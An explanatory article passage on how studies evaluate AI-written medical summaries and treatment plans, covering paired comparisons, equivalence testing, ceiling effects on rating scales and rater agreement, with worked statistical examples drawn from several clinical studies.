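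Raters can still disagree when they compare outputs in pairs. In the Stanford study, the intraclass correlations for the average of five readers were 0.63 for completeness, 0.56 for correctness and 0.38 for conciseness. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.11 for a single reader. One hospital doctor rated all 100 pairs of summaries of patients' questions equal for correctness, while a colleague gave the model an average lead of 2.0. The radiologists all favoured GPT-4 for completeness, but their average preferences ranged from 0.8 to 4.7. Raters evidently differ in how much they favour a source, and GatorOnco's formula leaves out this kind of difference.

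A more serious limitation for hospitals is that a paired comparison shows only which text is better. A rater comparing the vague and specific recommendations for the invented breast cancer patient might prefer either one or call them equally unsafe, but none of these answers would show that both could damage her heart. If raters scored each recommendation separately against a safety anchor, both would get a 1.

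Van Veen and colleagues added a harm analysis, but it has the same gap. When one summary in a pair was more complete or correct, physicians judged how much harm could come from using the worse summary instead of the better one. The team estimated the likelihood of harm at 14% for the experts' summaries and 12% for GPT-4's. They counted pairs that readers had judged similar as harmless, so if both summaries of a patient's record had left out the same allergy, the analysis would have recorded no harm.

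### What has changed since 2023

A hospital choosing a model now would learn little from GPT-4's 36%. The texts in the Stanford study were also short. The radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens, depending on the collection, and the progress notes about 1,000. The team left out summaries of doctor-patient conversations because the physicians would have had to read too much. Raters now face records of several thousand words. Reading the source takes most of their time, so reading a second summary adds relatively little. Showing raters pairs of summaries is therefore more practical for comparing two models, but not for comparing eight.

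Researchers have also run blinded evaluations of treatment plans, including GatorOnco's test and one by Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025) in *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*. Comparing pairs works less well for treatment plans than for summaries, which can be harmless even when they are the worse of the two, because the better of two plans may still be one that no patient should receive.

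GatorOnco's statistical analysis is a clearer improvement on the Stanford study. The Stanford team pooled the answers and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats five readers' opinions of one pair as five independent results. Its 1,500 answers on completeness came from only 300 pairs. GatorOnco's statistical model accounts for strict raters and difficult patients. It has no term for each plan, but one would be easy to add.

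A hospital could combine the two designs by having each oncologist score both plans for a patient side by side, using the same anchors, and then state a preference. The scores would show whether either plan is safe enough to use, and the preference would show which one the oncologist thinks is better when both earn a 4. Asking for a preference would add only a few seconds per patient, because the oncologist would have already read both plans.

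## Small differences between high scores: pathology summaries and clinic notes

Lyu and colleagues judged GatorOnco's plans to be as safe as the oncologists' because the scores did not differ significantly. That inference gets riskier as models improve, because most texts then score near the top of the scale and the remaining differences are small and rare.

A Northwestern University team reached a similar result with summaries of lung cancer pathology reports. These reports describe how a tumour looks under the microscope, which proteins it carries and which mutations it has. One patient's reports can run to dozens of pages from several hospitals. *Toward Automating the Summarization of Cancer Pathology Reports* (Liu, John, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used the reports of 94 patients who had a first consultation at a thoracic clinic between January 2019 and July 2023. The team summarised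 them with six models that a hospital can run on its own machines: Llama 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1. They compared these summaries with those in physicians' consultation notes, judging both against the original reports.

Four of the models scored higher than the physicians for completeness (P = 0.017 for DeepSeek-R1 and P < 0.0001 for Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2). None of the four differed from the physicians in correctness (P = 1.000). According to Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports*, a panel of oncologists scored accuracy, completeness, conciseness and potential clinical risk, and the models' lead in completeness was largest for molecular and genetic findings. That lead could matter because these findings often determine which drug a lung cancer patient gets.

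The physicians' summaries may reflect one doctor's habits. *Application of Large Language Models for Condensation of Oncopathological Reports*, a 2025 conference abstract on 94 cases from the same period, reports that every patient had seen the same thoracic radiation oncologist. A radiation oncologist could reasonably leave out a mutation that doesn't affect radiotherapy. Liu and colleagues mention multiple evaluators only for an additional assessment of Llama 3.1, which suggests that fewer people, perhaps one, scored the other models.

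The abstract also includes potential harm among the scores for the models' summaries, but it compares the models with physicians only on correctness and completeness. The claim that the models were as safe as the physicians would therefore have to rest on correctness. The ASCO Post's *Large Language Models May Generate Concise, Coherent Pathology Summaries, Reducing Physician Burden* went further and reported that the models were better than physicians at producing "accurate and comprehensive" summaries, although the raters found no difference in correctness. The models' summaries did score higher than the physicians' on every automatic measure of similarity to the original reports (P < 0.0001). In the conference abstract, these measures included ROUGE and BLEU, which are poor guides to clinical accuracy.

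### Three dangerous summaries and a P-value of 1.000

A P-value of 1.000 doesn't prove that two sets of scores are identical, because it can result from a correction for running many tests. The more models a team compares with physicians, the more likely it is that one comparison will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which the team used in the conference abstract, guards against this by multiplying each P-value by the number of comparisons and capping the result at 1. With six models, any uncorrected P-value above about 0.17 becomes 1.000.

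Suppose all 94 physician summaries score 5 for correctness. A hypothetical model also scores 5 on 91 patients but scores 1 on the other three, because each of those summaries contains an error that could harm the patient. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the team used, ignores the 91 ties, leaving three differences that all favour the physicians. If the model and the physicians were equally good, the probability of all three differences favouring the same side would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. Multiplying by six gives 1.5, which is capped at 1.000.

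| Dangerous summaries (physicians: none) | Uncorrected P | Corrected for six models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.047 |

The model would need eight dangerous summaries against none before the test found a significant difference.

Nothing suggests that the Northwestern models made errors like these. But three of the four correctness comparisons were closer to significance in the conference abstract than in the journal, where all four corrected P-values were 1.000. The abstract reported 1.000 for DeepSeek, 0.088 for Mistral, 0.064 for Llama 3.1 and 0.088 for Llama 3.2. A stricter correction doesn't easily explain the change, since DeepSeek's P-value for completeness rose only from 0.003 to 0.017. The team may have rescored some summaries. The abstract gives no correctness scores, so readers can't tell whether the near-significant differences favoured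 the models or the physicians.

### What an equivalence test needs

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend an equivalence test to tell whether a non-significant result means that there is no meaningful difference or only that the study couldn't detect one. The usual version works as follows:

1. Before seeing the scores, the researchers choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, called the margin.
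2. They test whether the data rule out that the model is worse by more than the margin, and separately whether the data rule out that it is better by more than the margin.
3. They claim equivalence only if the data rule out both. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

Drug regulators use this method to decide whether two versions of a medicine reach the bloodstream in equivalent amounts. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts has to fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

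In the invented example, the model's average is 0.13 points below the physicians', with a 90% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.25. The team could claim equivalence with a margin of 0.3 points, despite the three dangerous summaries, but not with a margin of 0.2, so the conclusion depends on the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance.

For safety, a hospital would probably do better to set the margin on the share of summaries with a dangerous error than on the average score, which can stay high despite a few such errors. It would also need only one side of the test, called a non-inferiority test, because a model that is safer than the physicians is acceptable. For rare errors, this test requires a large study. If the model and the physicians each made a dangerous error in 1% of summaries, a study would need about 1,200 patients to show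 reliably that the model's rate was less than one percentage point higher.

Researchers who use non-inferiority tests can misinterpret the results. *Comparison of medical history documentation efficiency and quality based on GPT-4o* used a non-inferiority margin of 5 points. Trainee doctors averaged 89.57 and GPT-4o averaged 88.94. The paper reported P > 0.05 as confirmation that GPT-4o was not inferior, but in a non-inferiority test, that result means the data have not ruled out a gap larger than the margin. GPT-4o may well have been within 5 points, since the observed gap was only 0.63, but the reported test doesn't establish that.

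An easier improvement is for studies to report the smallest difference they could reliably detect. *How Well Does ChatGPT-4o Reason?* found no significant differences between surgeons' and trainees' ratings of a chatbot's answers on hand surgery. It also calculated that it could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 to 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so it could easily have missed a gap of half a point.

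### Equal totals, unequal trust

A total score can make two sources look the same even when the raters did find differences. At a university hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Two clinicians scored each pair without knowing who had written which:

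| | GPT-4o | Physicians | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 | < 0.001 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 | < 0.001 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0.34 |
| Both clinicians would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% | |
| Neither clinician would trust it | 3.1% (9) | 0% | |

GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians'. They scored lower for completeness but higher for conciseness, so the totals were equal. The equal totals don't reflect that a missing management plan is worse for the patient than a wordy paragraph.

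When the clinicians had to say yes or no to using the summary in routine care, they rejected nine of GPT-4o's summaries and none from the other source. If the two sources were equally trustworthy, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 times. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge a ceiling effect in the scores and suggest that clinicians may have recognised the style of a language model and trusted it less. That could explain some of the rejections, but it is less likely to explain why 20 of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, half of them because they lacked the clinical course.

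The correctness scores are the weakest part of the study because the clinicians read the summaries without the full patient record. They flagged no invented facts, but they could have spotted only those that looked odd or conflicted with the other summary.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found similarly offsetting differences at NYU Langone Health in New York. Trainee doctors spent three minutes improving each summary, and senior doctors then compared a physician's version with an LLM's. The combined scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.46). But the senior doctors rated the LLM versions as more complete, and the physicians' versions as freer of invented or wrong statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, against 19 for the LLM versions.

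### Rubrics for 823 clinic encounters

Bunched scores also make it harder to judge the rubric itself. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, software that listens to a consultation and turns it into patient chart updates. Canvas Medical makes Hyperscribe, employs or contracts four of the nine authors, and paid for the clinicians' work on the rubrics.

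Of the 823 cases, 736 come from 168 real patients and 87 are synthetic. Most are excerpts from consultations in primary care, psychiatry, oncology and other fields. Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a list of atomic criteria, typically five, and gave every criterion a weight. An LLM scored how fully a note met each criterion, and the weighted average of these scores gave the note a result from 0 to 100%.

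The team accepted a rubric only if it reproduced its author's choice of best and worst notes. The LLM scored each of the two notes three times, and the lowest score for the best note had to beat the highest score for the worst one. Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the team used two per case. The accepted rubrics separated best from worst by a median of 83 percentage points. The procedure itself favors a large gap, because the clinicians wrote each rubric while looking at those two notes and the team discarded the rubrics that failed. When the notes are nearly alike, the rule also pushes clinicians to weight a trivial difference heavily, and one clinician described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference."

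Shah and colleagues then had seven versions of Hyperscribe write ten notes for each case and ranked the ten under each rubric. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every possible pair of notes. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same note ahead, and discordant if they don't. With no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

so τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten notes make 45 pairs. If two rubrics order 35 pairs the same way and 10 differently, τ is 25/45, or 0.56.

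| | Versions 1 to 4 | Versions 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 83–84% | 94–95% |
| Top quarter of scores starts at | 89–90% | 100% |
| τ between two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| τ between a clinician's and an LLM's rubric | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

When the team switched to newer models, the notes improved and agreement between the clinicians' rubrics fell. The LLM scored the later notes using rubrics the clinicians had already written. Only the notes had changed, so careless scoring by the clinicians can't explain the fall.

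Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to the ceiling and the rise in the last row partly to "LLM rubric improvement". The second explanation doesn't fit their own account, because OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per case, 823 in all, and the team seems to have used the same ones throughout. If so, the rubrics can't have improved. The newer notes may have differed in ways that earn higher scores on both kinds of rubric. The result still has practical value, since an LLM rubric cost about $0.02 and a clinician's about $29.50.

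### Why raters agree less about good texts

Suppose two raters score five notes out of 100, and each misjudges a note's real quality by up to 4 points. They do this for a mixed batch of notes and again for a batch in which every note is good:

| Note | Mixed: real quality | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | All good: real quality | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 99 | 92 | 95 | 99 | 92 |
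| B | 80 | 77 | 84 | 94 | 91 | 98 |
| C | 65 | 67 | 63 | 93 | 95 | 91 |
| D | 50 | 46 | 53 | 92 | 88 | 95 |
| E | 35 | 38 | 31 | 91 | 94 | 87 |

The raters make identical errors in both batches. In the mixed batch, the notes are 15 points apart, so the errors never change the order and τ is 1. In the good batch, the notes are one point apart, so the errors determine the order. The raters agree on four pairs and disagree on six, so τ is −0.2. Narrowing the spread of scores lowers τ here, just as widening it raised the PDSQI-9 reliability figures when the developers added bad summaries.

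If two raters gave every good note 5 out of 5, they would agree perfectly, but neither a rank correlation nor Cohen's kappa could be calculated. Measures of agreement can therefore give very different results when most scores are near the top of the scale. Mehri and colleagues reported agreement of 0.87 for GPT-4o's total scores using Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when scores bunch together. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts rated 79% of a chatbot's answers favourably for clarity, but the intraclass correlation was −0.18.

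Low agreement among good texts can therefore occur with either a sound rubric or a bad one. A hospital can find out which it has by giving the same raters a batch that includes notes with planted faults. If agreement rises, the raters can use the rubric and the original notes were too similar. Shah and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of scores beside any agreement figure.

In versions 5 to 7, three quarters of the scores were 80% or higher, but the standard deviation was still about 28 points, which is possible only if some scores were very low. For example, the standard deviation would be about 28 if one note in ten scored zero and the rest scored in the 80s and 90s. A median of 95% does not reflect these low scores.

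### Six regimens and two haematologists

Some comparisons are too small to separate the models, whether or not scores cluster near the maximum. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* (Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), four models each wrote a synopsis of the evidence for six treatments of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and a related disease, AL amyloidosis. Two haematologists scored all 24 synopses without knowing which model had written them. The models are long out of date, and the paper's abstract and methods are inconsistent about whether the Llama model was version 3.1 or 2.

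| Model | Accuracy, 1 to 5 (95% CI) | Needs only minimal editing (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 3.92 (3.54–4.29) | 67% (39–95%) |
| GPT-4 | 3.25 (2.76–3.74) | 33% (6–61%) |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3.17 (2.54–3.80) | 17% (0–39%) |
| Llama | 1.92 (1.41–2.43) | 8% (0–25%) |

The study can show that Llama was worse than Claude but can't rank GPT-4 and Gemini. The share of Claude's synopses that an editor could use almost as written might be anywhere from well under half to nearly all.

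Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 12 scores for each model come from only six synopses. If the two haematologists' scores for the same synopsis correlated at 0.5, the interval for Claude's accuracy would run from about 3.3 to 4.5.

Both haematologists gave all six of Claude's synopses the top score for hallucinations, 4 out of 4. The paper reports this as 4.00 with a 95% confidence interval of 4.00 to 4.00, because the formula uses the spread of the scores, which was zero. That interval implies no uncertainty, but six synopses without hallucinations are compatible with a model that hallucinates in up to 39% of its synopses.

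The study also gives a rough way to tell a ceiling from a badly worded scale. Rubinstein and colleagues measured the haematologists' agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement:

| Criterion | Lowest model average | Highest model average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.67 | 4.00 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 1.92 | 3.92 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 2.83 | 4.50 | 0.76 |
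| Coherence | 3.33 | 4.33 | 0.35 |
| Clarity | 3.67 | 4.42 | 0.14 |
| Hallucinations (1 to 4) | 1.92 | 4.00 | 0.36 |

The haematologists agreed least on clarity, where the models scored most alike, so the low kappa may not be evidence of a problem with the rubric's wording. Agreement on hallucinations was also poor, even though the models' scores were far apart, which suggests a problem with the scale. Its options were "many", "some", "few" and "no" hallucinations, and those words don't specify where "few" ends and "some" begins.

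### Ways around the ceiling, and their costs

Harder cases spread the scores out. Only 4.4% of cases in the Hyperscribe study were high-acuity, and half of the transcripts had 419 words or fewer. A cancer hospital could include more records like the invented breast cancer patient's, which contains both an old, normal LVEF and a recent, low one. Doctors have to find or write such cases, and each takes longer to read. Including them also means that the overall failure rate no longer reflects ordinary patients, so the hospital should report the hard cases separately.

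Finer anchors at the top of the scale would split the 5s into, for example, summaries that a doctor would sign unchanged and summaries that need a word or two of editing. Where nearly every summary scores close to 5, as in CliCARE, this could show which model saves more editing time. But raters would have more definitions to learn and would probably disagree more, because the remaining differences are partly a matter of taste. Finer anchors do the least for safety, since all the texts they separate are already acceptable.

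Forced ranking always produces an order, so raters may rank texts that don't meaningfully differ. Clinicians who couldn't see which company's model had written a Hyperscribe note were still more likely to pick Anthropic's as the best than OpenAI's. The senior doctors at NYU Langone could call two summaries equal, but they gave exactly the same answer only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the question. Like a paired comparison, a ranking also can't show that every text in it is unsafe.

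Counting errors separates good summaries more clearly than a quality scale with vague top scores, because a summary with no errors differs plainly from one with two. It takes longer, since somebody has to check every statement and look for omissions, and the errors also need to be graded for harm. Counting edits is quicker but less trustworthy. At NYU Langone, trainees changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians', but senior doctors then found more invented or wrong statements in the edited LLM versions. The trainees may have changed less of the LLM's text partly because they missed errors in fluent writing.

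For patients, the most useful figure is probably the share of texts that fail a minimum safety standard. A text could fail, for example, if it leaves out or misstates a fact that would change the next treatment. The invented summary would fail however well it read. Estimating this share precisely requires a large sample. If none of 94 summaries failed, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

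The hospital also has to look at why each text received its score. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons gave a model's summaries an average of 3.56 for correctness, which the researchers considered acceptable for drafts that a doctor would check. But 35 of the 150 ratings were a 1 or a 2. Of those, 26 came from cases in which the date relative to the operation appeared to be wrong, which a developer might fix with a single change. The other nine involved details of care around the operation, such as the wording of medication.
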